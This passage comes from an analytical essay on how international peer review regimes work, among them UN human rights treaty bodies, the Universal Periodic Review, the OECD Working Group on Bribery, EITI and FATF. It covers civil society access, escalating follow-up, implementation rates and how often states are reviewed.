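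The rules of the UN anti-corruption review encourage governments to let reviewers meet outsiders but do not require it. The UNCAC Coalition's *Strengthening the UNCAC Implementation Review Mechanism* (2022) found that governments often did not announce when a visit would take place, and that most reports revealed little or nothing about whom the reviewers had met. A government could therefore invite only friendly groups without readers of the report noticing.

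The Organization of American States' anti-corruption review is much more open. It posts submissions from civil society groups online, and its reviewers meet the groups that sent them. Those groups can also present recommendations to the expert committee before its plenary. An annex to each report lists the meetings and who attended.

The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) gives outsiders a share in decisions. Its member countries disclose what oil, gas and mining companies pay their governments. In each country, a board of officials, companies and campaigners oversees the disclosures, and the international board that judges countries' progress has a similar membership. Campaigners can therefore press for a subject themselves instead of relying on a reviewer to raise it. But they also have to reach agreement with the companies and officials whose conduct they want to expose,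 and they may find it awkward to criticize a report they helped to produce.

### How reviews enter domestic politics

Creamer and Simmons (2020), in *The Proof is in the Process*, looked for signs that treaty body reviews affect domestic politics. Statistical studies had already linked repeated reporting to better human rights practices, and Creamer and Simmons wanted to know how reporting might improve them. They examined the treaties on civil and political rights, torture, women's rights and children's rights, from the first government reports until 2014 (2011 for torture).

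The average number of shadow reports that groups submitted for each government report rose for all four treaties, most sharply for women's rights and for civil and political rights. Domestic groups increasingly took the lead in writing them. Counting reports may understate how many groups took part, since broad coalitions often submit one report together. But the UN has posted shadow reports reliably only since about 2007 (2009 for children's rights), so part of the apparent growth may come from better records.

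Creamer and Simmons also searched Latin American newspapers for articles about the reviews, covering 15 countries for the torture treaty and ten for the women's rights treaty. Coverage peaked in the year of a review, as expected, because they counted only articles that mentioned the review session or the committee's recommendations. The more telling result is that newspapers still published more of these articles in the year after a review than in the years before it. Many of the articles criticised the government.

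Some politicians and judges used the committees' findings too. Argentine legislators cited the Committee against Torture when they called for prison reform, and Mexican legislators relied on recommendations from the women's rights committee when they amended a law on violence against women. After 107 suspected gang members died in a Honduran prison, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ordered Honduras to change a criminal law that three treaty bodies had already criticised.

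Governments' own reports became more candid. Creamer and Simmons read every report under the four treaties and scored each from 0 to 1 on whether the government admitted shortcomings and described how it would fix them. Average scores rose over the decades, though less consistently in recent years for children's rights and for civil and political rights. Governments also responded more fully to the committees' earlier recommendations. In 1990, fewer than 10% of reports to the Human Rights Committee contained relevant statistics. That share rose between about 1995 and 2005 and has fluctuated since. Creamer and Simmons could not check whether the statistics were accurate.

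One interpretation of the greater candour is that officials have begun to accept the committees' standards. Shadow reports may also have contributed, because a government gains less by hiding a problem that campaigners are about to reveal. Or officials may simply have learned what kind of report the committees praise.

Creamer and Simmons do not test whether any of these mechanisms improves human rights. Their evidence shows that reviews reach newspapers, parliaments and courts, which must happen for public pressure to work. The evidence comes mostly from Latin America, which they chose partly because its countries have fairly democratic institutions, active campaign groups and some press freedom. Reviews probably get less attention where these are missing.

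### What groups say about the Universal Periodic Review

Storey and Oleschuk, of Birmingham City University, surveyed 59 organisations that had taken part in the Universal Periodic Review and interviewed representatives of 12. Most found the review useful, especially in combination with other UN procedures and campaigning at home. They were much less happy with their experience of helping to put recommendations into practice afterwards, which they rated 4.49 out of 10 on average.

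Organisations often complained that governments choose whom to consult. A coalition working on Kazakhstan said officials invited some groups to discuss the recommendations but not others. Just Fair said that taking part in Britain depended on getting a "tap on the shoulder", and that the government allowed very little time for comments. Other organisations felt that officials treated them as opponents, or met them only to be able to say they had done so.

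Some groups nevertheless put the recommendations to good use. The Háttér Society, a Hungarian LGBTQ+ organisation, turns them into its own demands and argues for these in a working group that the government set up. The society called the working group one of the best of its kind, even though the government is "quite hostile". In South Africa, a task force on albinism credited the review with contributing to a hate crimes law that Sierra Leone had recommended. The task force is now trying to make sure the police know how to apply the law.

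It is often hard to tell how much the review contributed. In 2018 France recommended that Botswana extend HIV programmes to foreigners. Botswana noted the recommendation without accepting it, but began offering foreigners treatment in 2019, after an African campaign against AIDS raised the matter with the president. Storey and Oleschuk conclude that groups should keep using recommendations that a government has not accepted. The advice is sensible, but the campaign might have succeeded without France's recommendation.

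The survey probably makes access look better than it is. It included only groups that had already taken part, so it missed any that fear or lack of money had kept away. Just three of the 59 were from Latin America and the Caribbean. Storey also leads a university project that submits evidence to the review and trains others to do so, and many of the report's proposals would give such groups a larger role. The low score for follow-up is more convincing because it comes from people who mostly like the review.

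### Independence, safety and money

Several governments, including those of China, Singapore and Bulgaria, have complained that treaty bodies rely too heavily on unverified claims from campaigners. Committee members partly address this objection by basing questions on the claims, which gives the government a chance to reply. Creamer and Simmons describe how a local foundation for victims of violence contradicted Ecuador's account of its treatment of detainees. The Committee against Torture then reflected the foundation's concerns in its conclusions. If members had heard only from the government, they might have missed the problem.

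Governments can also create or pay for groups that praise them. Such groups could take up space in the ten-page summary, or speaking time when the Human Rights Council adopts a report. They make the growth in shadow reports harder to interpret, because a group based in the country may not be independent of its government. The EITI's rules let companies and campaigners choose their own representatives, which makes it harder for a government to fill a board with its supporters.

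Another remedy would be to make groups disclose who funds them, but this could harm independent ones. The Háttér Society told Storey and Oleschuk that critics had accused it of serving foreign governments after it won international grants.

Many groups face reprisals connected with the Universal Periodic Review. *Beyond the Procedure* (Parra, 2016) cites reports of detentions and travel bans in China and Sudan, smears in Honduras and Venezuela, and harassment through the courts in the Maldives. Sudanese officials confiscated activists' passports at the airport to stop them from attending the meetings in Geneva. The UN asks people to report reprisals, but the coalition working on Kazakhstan said that no international body had helped when it suffered them. A German human rights network suggested that embassy staff accompany activists to the airport.

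Regimes that give campaigners a formal role have more reason to protect them, and some can penalise a government that doesn't. According to *Peer Pressure and Peer Learning in Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives*, an EITI committee investigates reports of harassment and can recommend action to the board. The Open Government Partnership, in which governments and civil society draw up reform plans together, declared Azerbaijan inactive in 2016 for restricting civil society. Such penalties can lead a country to leave, as Azerbaijan did when the EITI suspended it in 2017, also over its treatment of campaigners.

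Cost limits who takes part, even in safe countries. The Háttér Society said even an organisation of its size found it hard to afford a few days in Geneva, and a Kenyan group said its representative had to pay personally to attend a three-day workshop. Just Fair decided that the meetings before Britain's review were not worth the cost. Groups can save money by lobbying diplomats online or working together. An Ethiopian consortium, for instance, divided its evidence into more than ten submissions on different subjects, so that each could go into detail. Creamer and Simmons favour holding some treaty body sessions outside Geneva, which would make it easier for local groups and journalists to attend.

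Where a government has closed down independent groups and newspapers, organisations abroad can still supply evidence, but few people inside the country can safely use the findings. A campaign group told Storey and Oleschuk that Vietnam's government had not taken civil society's recommendations seriously in two successive reviews.

Good information may achieve little if the other governments are unwilling to act on it. The African peer review of governance, which involves civil society, identified the risk of election violence in Kenya, xenophobia in South Africa and renewed political violence in Mozambique. *Peer Pressure and Peer Learning in Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives* reports that African leaders did not press the three governments to keep these dangers from becoming crises. Few heads of state attended the meetings on the reviews, and those who did mostly praised one another.

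## What happens after the report

After a review meeting, the other governments turn to the next country, and the one they have just criticised can easily ignore their recommendations. Follow-up makes this harder because the government has to report back on what it has done. A state that ignores recommendations from the Universal Periodic Review may hear nothing more from its peers until its next review about five years later, whereas one that ignores the Working Group on Bribery may face letters to its ministers, a visit from senior officials and a second evaluation.

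### How the Working Group on Bribery escalates

The Working Group reviews countries in phases, each more demanding than the last. In Phase 1, members only checked whether a country's laws met the convention. In Phase 2, they examined how the country applied those laws. Phase 3 focused on enforcement, and Phase 4 keeps that focus but also covers problems specific to each country.

Under the OECD's Phase 4 guide, the reviewed state has two years to report in writing on every recommendation. If it has done nothing about one, it must explain why. The examiners and OECD staff propose whether each recommendation counts as implemented, partly implemented or not implemented. The whole group then decides, and again the reviewed state has no veto. The OECD publishes the result.

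Countries can leave many recommendations unimplemented. At its two-year follow-up, Italy had fully implemented 18 recommendations, partly implemented seven and not implemented 23, according to the National Law Review's *Italy's Failure to Uphold Anti-Bribery Convention Exposed by OECD Report* (2025). Chile had to submit an additional report on 18 outstanding recommendations, and the OECD's *Public Summary Record* (2023) of the March meeting notes a lack of progress on all but one.

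If a country fails to act on important recommendations, members can demand more reports or repeat the evaluation, which they call Phase 4bis. They can also take a range of other measures. The right-hand column shows where they were using these in early 2025, according to the OECD's *Public Summary Record* (2025) of the group's March meeting:

| Measure | What the group does | Countries |
|---|---|---|
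| Faster reporting | Asks for progress reports at short intervals | Germany |
| Monitoring sub-group | Has a few members follow one country closely | Hungary |
| Letter | Writes to the responsible minister | Norway, Spain |
| Diplomatic engagement | Invites the country's ambassador to a meeting | Denmark |
| Action plan | Asks the state for a detailed plan and assesses it | Hungary, Mexico, Poland |
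| Mission | Sends experts or senior delegates to the country | Peru, Slovenia |
| Public statement | Criticises the country openly | None |
| Due diligence warning | Advises businesses to check the country's companies more carefully | None |
| Priority list | Names the unimplemented recommendation online | None |
| Suspension | Publicly holds the country back from the next phase | None |

The current guide makes suspension optional, and members must reconsider each suspension at least every two years. This is less strict than the rule Jongen describes, under which states cannot move to the next phase until they have adequately implemented earlier recommendations.

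Members can take the measures in any order, so they can choose one that suits the problem. Denmark had only missed its reporting deadlines, and its delegates apologised. In Peru the concerns included the independence of prosecutors, so the group sent a high-level mission. The drawback is that no penalty follows automatically. At every step, members must agree to put more pressure on a fellow member, and some may expect to face the same pressure soon.

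Escalation can also take years. The OECD's *Public Summary Record* (2023) shows that Argentina was still reporting on its repeat Phase 3 evaluation in June 2023. The group had completed that evaluation in 2017. Russia had fully implemented only 10 of its 50 recommendations by 2016, according to the anti-corruption portal anticor.world. The group then required a report every six months, and by the time it sent a high-level mission to Moscow in April 2019, Russia had implemented most of the recommendations. Persistence seems to have helped, though the portal describes the process mainly as correcting legislation, which is easier than prosecuting companies.

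The OECD now has an online dashboard that shows which countries are subject to extra measures, and staff update it after each meeting. Previously, outsiders had to search through meeting records to find this out.

### What delegates fear most

In 2015 Jongen surveyed the delegates and OECD staff involved in the Working Group and received 74 responses, from just under 40% of those invited. About 76% thought the group exerted peer pressure "to a large extent" or "completely", while 51% thought the same of public pressure. Nine in ten delegates felt under pressure to carry out the recommendations their country had received.

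Jongen also interviewed 15 delegates and two OECD officials between 2014 and 2020. They described tense meetings, and one delegate recalled "quite a lot of aggression". Delegates most feared a repeat evaluation, which takes officials in several ministries away from their normal work. One called it "the very worst of the bad things that could happen to us". In several cases the threat alone led a government to make at least a minimal effort.

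However, this penalty falls largely on the wrong people. Many delegates work for justice ministries or prosecution services, and some already want reform but need help from finance ministries and politicians who never attend the meetings. One delegate who had told the government about a negative report said "it hardly caused a stir".

High-level missions and letters to ministers address this problem by taking the criticism to people who can change a law or a budget. Interviewees said several missions had prompted reforms. Critical press statements can also reach people outside the group, and delegates take them seriously enough that they sometimes spend longer negotiating the press release than the report. But few voters care much about bribes their country's companies pay abroad, which limits the effect of publicity.

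Interviewees also complained of underfunded police and overworked prosecutors. More training would have a limited effect, because governments decide how many investigators to pay for, and many delegates said foreign bribery was not a priority at home. Jongen concludes that the group is good at creating pressure but depends on political will for results. People who value the group may have been more likely to answer the survey. The survey was also done before Phase 4 began, so its percentages are of little use for judging the newer measures.

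### Uneven enforcement

This pressure has not led most countries to enforce the convention vigorously. By the end of 2024, its members had convicted or sanctioned at least 752 individuals and 315 companies for foreign bribery in criminal proceedings, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the world's largest economies are combatting international corruption* (2026). But 16 of the 46 countries then in the convention had never reported a sanction of any kind. New criminal sanctions on individuals fell from about 30 a year between 1999 and 2021 to about 22 a year from 2022 to 2024. Most of the recent growth came from cases against companies, which the OECD thinks reflects wider use of settlements without a trial.

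Transparency International judges countries more strictly, by comparing their enforcement with their share of world exports. It counted seven active enforcers in 2018 and four in 2020. In *Exporting Corruption 2022*, only Switzerland and the United States remained, with 11.8% of world exports between them. The pandemic disrupted investigations, but the decline began in 2018, according to Transparency International UK's *Report finds just two of world's 47 biggest exporters actively enforce against cross-border bribery*.

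One of those two countries, the United States, then reconsidered its enforcement. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in enforcing the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American law against bribing foreign officials. At the Working Group's meeting the next month, other members expressed concern and invited the United States to report back in June. By then the Justice Department had issued narrower guidelines for such cases. The group's measures are designed for members that keep failing to comply, so it had no quick response when a large member changed its policy.

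Low enforcement figures do not prove that the reviews failed. A small country with few exporters may have no cases to bring, and successful deterrence would eventually reduce the number of prosecutions. Bribery also appears to have fallen after Phase 3, according to the studies of Vietnam and of cross-border cases. That is possible even with patchy enforcement, because American prosecutors can pursue many foreign companies. But if a few active countries do most of the deterring and follow-up doesn't get the others to enforce, the whole system depends heavily on those few.

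### The UK Bribery Act

The best-known reform linked to the Working Group is the UK Bribery Act of 2010. When Britain joined the convention, its bribery law consisted of old court-made offences and statutes passed between 1889 and 1916. OECD reviewers criticised this law from their first review onwards. The government published a draft bill in 2003 but withdrew it after a parliamentary committee attacked the drafting, and little happened for several years.

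In December 2006 the Serious Fraud Office dropped an investigation into arms sales by the British company BAE Systems to Saudi Arabia. The Saudis had threatened to stop cooperating with Britain against terrorism. The decision caused an outcry, partly because the convention bans letting diplomatic relations influence bribery cases.

The Working Group responded with a repeat evaluation. In its October 2008 report, it criticised Britain's failure to reform its law and warned that business partners and development banks might need to examine British companies more carefully. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, published a new draft bill the following month. Parliament passed the Bribery Act in April 2010. Among other things, it makes companies liable for failing to prevent bribery unless they had adequate safeguards.

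Jongen attributes the Act to the group's threat against British companies but also uses it as an example of reform after a scandal. Nobody has measured how much the threat and the scandal each contributed. The timing suggests that the scandal mattered a great deal, since years of criticism before 2006 had not produced a new law. But the scandal and the review can't be fully separated. Without the convention, ministers could have defended the BAE decision purely on national security grounds, and they might have waited for the outcry to fade if there had been no repeat evaluation.

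The scandal is probably the main reason Britain acted when it did. The reviews had already identified what was wrong with the law, and the repeat evaluation kept up the pressure while officials worked on a replacement. Germany similarly increased enforcement after a corruption scandal at the engineering company Siemens. One of Jongen's interviewees concluded that delegates can only "hope for a large foreign bribery scandal". If so, follow-up may achieve most by keeping a detailed list of reforms ready for when politicians want one.

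Passing the Act was also only implementation and did not ensure vigorous enforcement. By 2022, Transparency International no longer counted Britain as an active enforcer.

### Follow-up in other regimes

GRECO follows up through compliance rounds. A member normally has 18 months to report on its progress, and GRECO then judges whether it has dealt with each recommendation satisfactorily, partly or not at all. If the overall result is unsatisfactory, GRECO sets shorter deadlines. It can then press the head of the country's delegation, followed by its ambassador and its foreign minister, and may send a high-level mission. This approach is similar to the Working Group's, but the steps follow a more predictable order.

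FATF relies more on deadlines. In its current round, each country receives a short list of key actions and normally has three years to complete them. Countries with lesser problems go into regular follow-up, while those with serious ones go into enhanced follow-up and report more often. In the previous round, follow-up between full reviews dealt mostly with gaps in the law. The key actions also address weak results, such as too few money-laundering investigations. A country that makes too little progress risks appearing on FATF's public lists, a much harsher penalty than any the Working Group normally uses.

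The IAEA relies on follow-up missions rather than escalation. A country that has invited specialists to examine its nuclear regulator is expected to invite a follow-up mission a few years later, and a reviewed power plant usually receives one after about 18 months. The reviewers go through the earlier recommendations and decide which they can close. This gives a willing government an independent check that its changes worked, but a reluctant government can put off the invitation.

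The UN anti-corruption review has so far relied mainly on voluntary updates. Huter (2026) reports in *Coalition Welcomes The Adoption Of The Documents For The Next Phase* that the parties have now adopted the documents for the next phase, which should follow up earlier findings.

Follow-up in the Universal Periodic Review is voluntary too. The UN's human rights chief writes to the country's foreign minister after each review, and governments can submit a progress report midway between reviews. *The Universal Periodic Review and the UK* (Lane, 2026) counts 89 states that have sent at least one such report over three completed cycles, and only 26 that have sent one in every cycle. Those 26 include Azerbaijan and Bahrain as well as Denmark and Sweden, so regular reporting is a poor guide to a country's human rights record.

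### How many human rights recommendations states carry out

Two groups have estimated how many recommendations from the Universal Periodic Review's first cycle states implemented, and their results differ widely:

| | UPR Info | Universal Rights Group |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 165 | 74 |
| Timing | Midway to the next review | Around the next review |
| Main source | Civil society groups | Governments' own reports |
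| Fully implemented | 18% | 48% |
| Partly implemented | 30% | 20% |
| Total | 48% | 68% |

For Latin America and the Caribbean, UPR Info found that states had fully implemented 12% of recommendations, while the Universal Rights Group found 53%. Governments had about two more years to act in the Universal Rights Group's study, which may explain part of the difference, but Lane thinks the main reason is probably who supplied the information. Lane averages the two studies to balance the optimism of governments against the scepticism of campaigners, and arrives at 33% fully and 25% partly implemented. The average is a rough guide at best, since the studies cover different countries at different times and nobody knows how far off each one is.

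Even an accurate rate would not measure the review's effect, since a government may have acted for other reasons. Lane criticises UPR Info for presenting reforms in ten countries as "direct results" of the review without ruling out other causes. A better test would compare similar reforms that reviewers did and did not recommend, but states choose what to recommend partly based on what is already under discussion.

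Implementation rates are also hard to compare across cycles. The average state received 111 recommendations in the first cycle and 210 in the third. If a government carries out the same number of reforms in both cycles, its rate will fall by almost half.

### Britain's record in the Universal Periodic Review

Lane's study of Britain shows how a government can take part conscientiously without changing much. Ministers have led every British delegation, answered most of the questions and sent a progress report in each completed cycle. Yet Britain accepted 63% of recommendations in the first cycle and only 41% in the third, the lowest share in its regional group and below the world average of 75%. In the fourth cycle it accepted 40% and "partially accepted" another 15%, a category the rules do not provide for.

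It is hard to tell how many of the recommendations were carried out. An outside researcher found that Britain had fully implemented 55% from the first cycle, the highest rate among the nine countries examined. For the second cycle, the government's own report implies 57%. The British Institute of Human Rights, drawing on evidence from 174 organisations, examined about 70% of the same recommendations and judged that the government had met only 4.5% of them.

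For the third cycle, Lane uses assessments by Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission. Of 36 human rights topics linked to the recommendations, the commission found moderate progress in two, limited progress in 17, no progress in eight and a decline in nine. These assessments measure the state of human rights more than whether the government carried out the recommendations. A government can carry out a recommendation on immigration, for example, while its other policies make migrants worse off.

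Lane suggests that Britain's behaviour resembles "ritualism", a term from the scholars Hilary Charlesworth and Emma Larking for taking part in reports and meetings while remaining indifferent to improving rights. The government's third progress report fits this description, because for about a third of the recommendations it said only that Britain's position was unchanged. Lane also considers a more charitable explanation, that the work has become too large. Britain received 35 recommendations in 2008 and 331 in 2022, and in 2017 it led a statement in which 63 countries promised restraint in making recommendations.

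Lane thinks the lack of compulsory follow-up may encourage ritualism. Britain's experience with the Working Group on Bribery, where the reviewers came back, repeated their evaluation and threatened consequences for British companies, gives this some support. But bribery law had also become an embarrassment to exporters. Many of the human rights recommendations Britain rejected were to join treaties it did not want, so stronger follow-up might have made less difference to those.

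### Proposals for the adoption stage

The Human Rights Council formally adopts the outcome of each Universal Periodic Review a few months after the discussion. At this meeting the reviewed state often repeats explanations it has already given in writing, and other states congratulate it. UPR Info's *Strengthening the Universal Periodic Review* (2026) proposes turning the meeting into the start of implementation. The reviewed state would announce its priorities, a timetable and which parts of government will coordinate the work. Other states would ask how it plans to carry out their recommendations and offer money or expertise.

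This proposal would cost little and need no new treaty. A timetable would also give campaigners something definite to check midway between reviews. But it would not oblige a government to announce a plan or keep to it. The proposal seems most likely to help governments that already intend to act but have not organised the work. A government practising ritualism could present an impressive plan and then ignore it.

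UPR Info also suggests letting states submit recommendations in advance through an online platform. States could support one another's proposals instead of repeating them, and tick a box to offer help carrying them out. Each state would still have to speak at the review for its recommendations to count, and there might be a limit on how many it could make. Fewer and clearer recommendations would be easier to follow up, and an offer of help would give the recommending state a reason to ask later what was done about its advice.

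## How often states are reviewed

Follow-up matters most when the next full review is many years away. The IMF examines most economies every year, whereas a country's nuclear regulator may go a decade between visits from an IAEA team. These are the usual gaps between full reviews:

| Regime | Subject | Usual gap |
|---|---|---|
| IMF surveillance | Economic policy | One year, or two for some members |
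| OECD Economic Surveys | Economic policy | Two years |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | National nuclear safety reports | Three years |
| World Trade Organization | Trade policy | Three, five or seven years, depending on the country's share of world trade |
| WANO | Nuclear power plants | Four years |
| Treaty bodies | Human rights | Two to five years on paper, often much longer |
| Universal Periodic Review | Human rights | Four and a half to five years |
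| OECD aid reviews | Foreign aid | Four to six years |
| FATF | Money laundering | Six years in the current round, about ten in the last |
| Working Group on Bribery | Foreign bribery | Often five to ten years |
| IAEA regulatory reviews | Nuclear regulators | About ten years |

The UN anti-corruption review does not run on a reliable schedule. Governments planned two five-year cycles starting in 2010, but the next phase does not begin until 2027.

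### What sets the interval

How fast a subject changes explains much of this range. Inflation or a budget deficit can change a lot in a year, so an old IMF report is of little use. A nuclear regulator's legal powers and staffing change more slowly, while AI companies release new models every few months.

Governments also need time to act. If reviewers return within a year, the law they asked for may still be before parliament. Even after the BAE scandal, Britain took 17 months to turn the Law Commission's draft into the Bribery Act. Two or three years is therefore a reasonable wait before checking on a new law, and roughly what the Working Group and FATF allow. Reviewers could check much sooner whether an agency has hired the inspectors it promised.

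An accident can shorten the interval between reviews. The World Association of Nuclear Operators reviewed each plant about every six years before the Fukushima accident and then moved to every four. A heavy workload tends to lengthen the interval. In 2019 the World Trade Organization, whose membership had grown, added a year to each of its three review intervals.

The interval between reviews has grown the most for the OECD's aid reviews. According to Iannantuoni and colleagues, donors were reviewed every year in the early 1960s, every two to three years in the 1980s and every four to six years since the 1990s. Growing membership is part of the reason. With 30 members, counting the EU, and five reviews a year, each member is reviewed every six years. But the committee also does fewer reviews than it used to. It averaged almost nine a year between 1962 and 2020, or 516 in total.

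Each review has meanwhile become more demanding. Later reports are more thorough than early ones and make more recommendations, in more specific terms. The committee seems to have accepted less frequent reviews in exchange for more thorough ones. That may suit a subject in which programmes run for years, but a government elected just after one review can now serve a full term without another.

### How many reviewers a cycle needs

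A regime can estimate its annual workload by dividing the number of states by the length of the cycle in years, then multiplying by the size of the review team and the weeks each member spends on a review. If 120 states agree to a six-year cycle, the regime must complete 20 reviews a year. If each review takes five people ten weeks, including preparation and drafting, the regime needs 1,000 person-weeks a year, or 25 full-time reviewers who each work 40 weeks on reviews. A three-year cycle would need 50 reviewers. The regime could instead keep 25 and halve the time spent on each review, but the reports would probably suffer.

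A shortage of meeting time can limit how often states are reviewed, even when there are enough staff. The UN women's rights convention had 188 parties in 2016 and requires a report at least every four years, so its committee should review 47 states a year. In a student thesis, Romero García notes that the committee usually reviews eight states per session. With three sessions a year, it can review 24 states, so each state is reviewed about every eight years. If the committee loses one session a year, the interval rises to almost 12 years.

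### Whether repeated reviews achieve more

A longer wait between reviews does little harm if one good review achieves as much as several. *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (Creamer and Simmons 2019) tested this on the Convention against Torture. Parties must report within a year of joining and at least every four years afterwards, and the Committee against Torture questions them on each report. The study covers 154 states from 1988 to 2014, and 53 of them had completed three or more rounds of review.

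Creamer and Simmons measured human rights with a score developed by the political scientist Christopher Fariss. They preferred it to the best-known score for torture alone because it allows for the possibility that observers now judge governments more strictly than before, and because it reflects other abuses that the committee regularly discusses, such as disappearances and state killings. A score of zero is the average for all countries and years, and one unit is one standard deviation.

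A simple comparison of countries that report often with those that don't would be misleading. Democracy, for instance, may make a government more willing to report, but earlier reviews may also have strengthened democracy. If researchers don't control for democracy, they will attribute its benefits to the reviews, but controlling for it may remove part of the reviews' own effect.

Creamer and Simmons therefore used a marginal structural model, which gives more weight to countries with unlikely review histories. For each country and year, they estimated how likely the country's actual review history was, given its wealth, population, institutions, treaty commitments and previous human rights score. In the simplest version of this method, a country whose history had a one-in-five chance counts five times, and one whose history had a four-in-five chance counts 1.25 times. After weighting, review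 history should no longer depend on the measured characteristics, so any remaining difference in scores is more likely to come from the reviews.

A single review raised a country's score two years later by an estimated 0.150, an effect barely distinguishable from zero. Each additional round a country had undergone raised its score by 0.235, which was statistically significant. For comparison, Argentina's score rose by 0.267 between 2004 and 2005, while President Néstor Kirchner was removing authoritarian figures from the leadership of the army and police. Ukraine's rose by 0.185 over the same period, after the Orange Revolution.

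Creamer and Simmons expected the effect to build with each review, because the committee's recommendations become more detailed and governments find it harder to go back on commitments they have repeated in public.

The companion study, *The Dynamic Impact of Periodic Review on Women's Rights* (Creamer and Simmons, 2018), also followed each country's accumulated history of reporting and review, and found a significant positive effect on women's rights. Creamer and Simmons read and scored all 621 reports that governments had sent to the women's rights committee between 1982 and 2014, according to *Assessing International Progress on Women's Rights*, a summary from the University of Pennsylvania's law school. The summary also reports that Mexican legislators cited the convention and the committee more often than others in the region, yet violence and discrimination against women remained a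 problem 20 years after Mexico joined.

### Whether better performers simply report more

Richer and larger countries are more likely to report on women's rights in any given year, and countries that have joined more human rights treaties are slightly more likely to. But good performers do not seem to have been the keenest to report under the torture convention, since countries that never reported started with better scores than the others. All groups improved, and those that took part in reviews overtook those that didn't.

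Governments may also report when they are about to improve, which is harder to rule out. Creamer and Simmons suggest that new democracies put off reporting until they are ready for the political consequences, and then submit unusually frank reports. Such a government might report and reform its police at the same time without the review having caused the reform. The weighting accounts for recent moves towards democracy but can't account for a minister's plans to reform.

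Creamer and Simmons calculated that their finding stays significant at the 5% level until participating countries' unexplained advantage over other countries reaches about 0.1, roughly two-fifths of the estimated effect. An advantage that large is plausible, so the study is good evidence, but not proof, that repeated review helps.

The results also concern the number of reviews, not the gap between them. A country with six reviews in 24 years may do better than one with three, but each review might achieve less if reviews come closer together. The reviewers were independent experts, so the findings may not apply to reviews by other governments.

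### Late reports and long queues

The actual gaps between reviews are often much longer than the official ones, because a treaty body normally waits for the government's report. South Africa sent its first report on women's rights in February 1998, its next in July 2009 and another in May 2019, according to Romero García. By the end of 2017, 25 of the 162 parties to the torture convention had never reported, and Somalia's first report was 26 years late. The Committee against Torture has begun to review such countries without a report.

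The committees can't keep up even with the reports they receive. ISHR, a Geneva organisation that supports human rights campaigners, cites UN figures showing that 143 of 197 states had 483 overdue reports between them at the end of 2023. Another 493 reports were awaiting review the following May. Creamer and Simmons found that the committees received an average of 129 reports a year up to 2017, so the queue held nearly four years of submissions at that rate. If states had submitted all their overdue reports, the queue would have almost doubled.

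Some of a state's report is out of date if a committee examines it years after it was submitted. IWRAW Asia Pacific's *Beyond the UN's walls* points out that delays also burden campaigners, whose own reports then have to cover more than four years of laws and policies.

A shortage of money at the UN has worsened the backlog of reviews. ISHR reports that six committees had to cancel one of their three annual sessions in 2025, which postponed at least 35 reviews. In 2026 five committees had shorter sessions, according to ISHR's *UN financial crisis*, and the women's rights committee cancelled its summer session.

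The treaty bodies' planned solution is a fixed calendar, with a full review every eight years and a more focused one after four. ISHR's *Treaty Bodies* welcomed the calendar's adoption. Eight years is close to what the women's rights committee could manage with three normal sessions a year. But Creamer and Simmons had advised against leaving eight years between reviews, because officials, journalists and campaigners would lose interest. The focused review partly answers this objection, if the committees have time to do it.

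Leiden Law Blog's *The Committee on the Rights of the Child 101* describes the UN human rights committees' plan for an eight-year calendar of state reviews as apparently stalled. ISHR's *At a crossroads* (2026) urges the UN to put the calendar in place, partly because the committees' funding formula is based on past work and a known timetable would let the UN budget for future reviews. Child Rights Connect's *38th Annual Meeting of Chairpersons of Human Rights Treaty Bodies* also supports the calendar but raises concerns about introducing it with so little meeting time.

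### Fatigue and ritual

Creamer and Simmons find little evidence for the common government claim that reports are late because states must report to so many committees. States that have joined more treaties are more likely to submit a report, and submitting one does not make a state less likely to submit the next. The quality of reports also tends to improve with practice. Creamer and Simmons think a lack of trained staff and data explains missing reports better than the number of reports due.

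Governments that join many treaties may report diligently because they care more about human rights or have larger ministries, so their diligence doesn't show that reporting takes little work. A small country can be willing to report but have only two officials to do it.

Reporting can also become a ritual done for its own sake, as Lane suspected it had in Britain. Creamer and Simmons acknowledge this risk but argue that officials who think they are going through the motions may still end up having a serious discussion. Shortening reports may help more than requiring them less often. Treaty bodies increasingly use a simplified procedure in which the committee sends its questions first and the government's answers count as its report. Officials then spend less time on material the committee did not request, and the committee has more control over the pace.

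### Fixed, risk-based and event-triggered schedules

Most regimes review every country on a fixed schedule, whatever its record. No government can complain that reviewers have singled it out, and companies and campaigners can prepare. However, a fixed schedule takes as much effort for a well-run country as for a badly run one, and reviewers miss whatever happens just after they leave. UN delegates raised the second problem in 1965, when they were drafting the convention on racial discrimination. According to Creamer and Simmons, the delegates considered periodic reports useful but insufficient, since nobody could intervene at the time of a violation.

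A risk-based schedule sends reviewers where problems seem most likely or would do the most harm. ICAO used to audit states in fixed cycles, but it now monitors all of them continuously and uses safety data and earlier results to help decide which to visit. The World Trade Organization uses a simpler schedule and reviews the four largest traders most often. Trade shares are hard to dispute, but they only measure a country's importance and don't reflect its conduct.

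Selecting states for review by measured risk can miss problems that don't appear in existing data, and without a visit those problems may stay out of the data. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, many economists thought the largest Western banking systems were safe. Selection can also feel like an accusation, which gives governments a reason to lobby over how the regime measures risk.

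An event-triggered review starts when something goes wrong. Under EU law, a member state must promptly invite an international peer review after a nuclear accident that calls for emergency measures outside the plant. GRECO can examine a member between rounds if a reform appears to threaten its standards, as it did in 2018 over changes to the justice systems in Poland and Romania. The BAE decision similarly prompted the Working Group to evaluate Britain again, at a time when politicians were under pressure to act.

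Reviews triggered by alarming events miss gradual decline, which may never produce such an event, and anything a government hides. A country with a free press could therefore face more reviews than a repressive one that behaves worse. The rules also have to specify who can start a review, because if all members must agree, some may block a review to protect an ally.

A regime can set a fixed maximum gap between reviews and keep the power to review a country early, but it then needs spare reviewers. In the example of 120 states, three extra reviews a year would take another 150 person-weeks, or nearly four more full-time reviewers.

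## Which features go with change when regimes are compared

A study of a single review can rarely show how much its design matters, because every country in it goes through much the same procedure. Comparing whole regimes could help, but few researchers have done so, and they have mostly measured how much pressure participants feel, not what governments or firms do afterwards.

### Where pressure comes from

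*Background paper on peer review in financial integrity matters* (Carraro and Jongen, 2020) draws on a research project at Maastricht University led by Thomas Conzelmann. In 2019, Carraro, Conzelmann and Jongen published a comparison of five peer reviews covering corruption, human rights, and trade and economic policy. They surveyed and interviewed participants to find out why some reviews put more pressure on governments than others.

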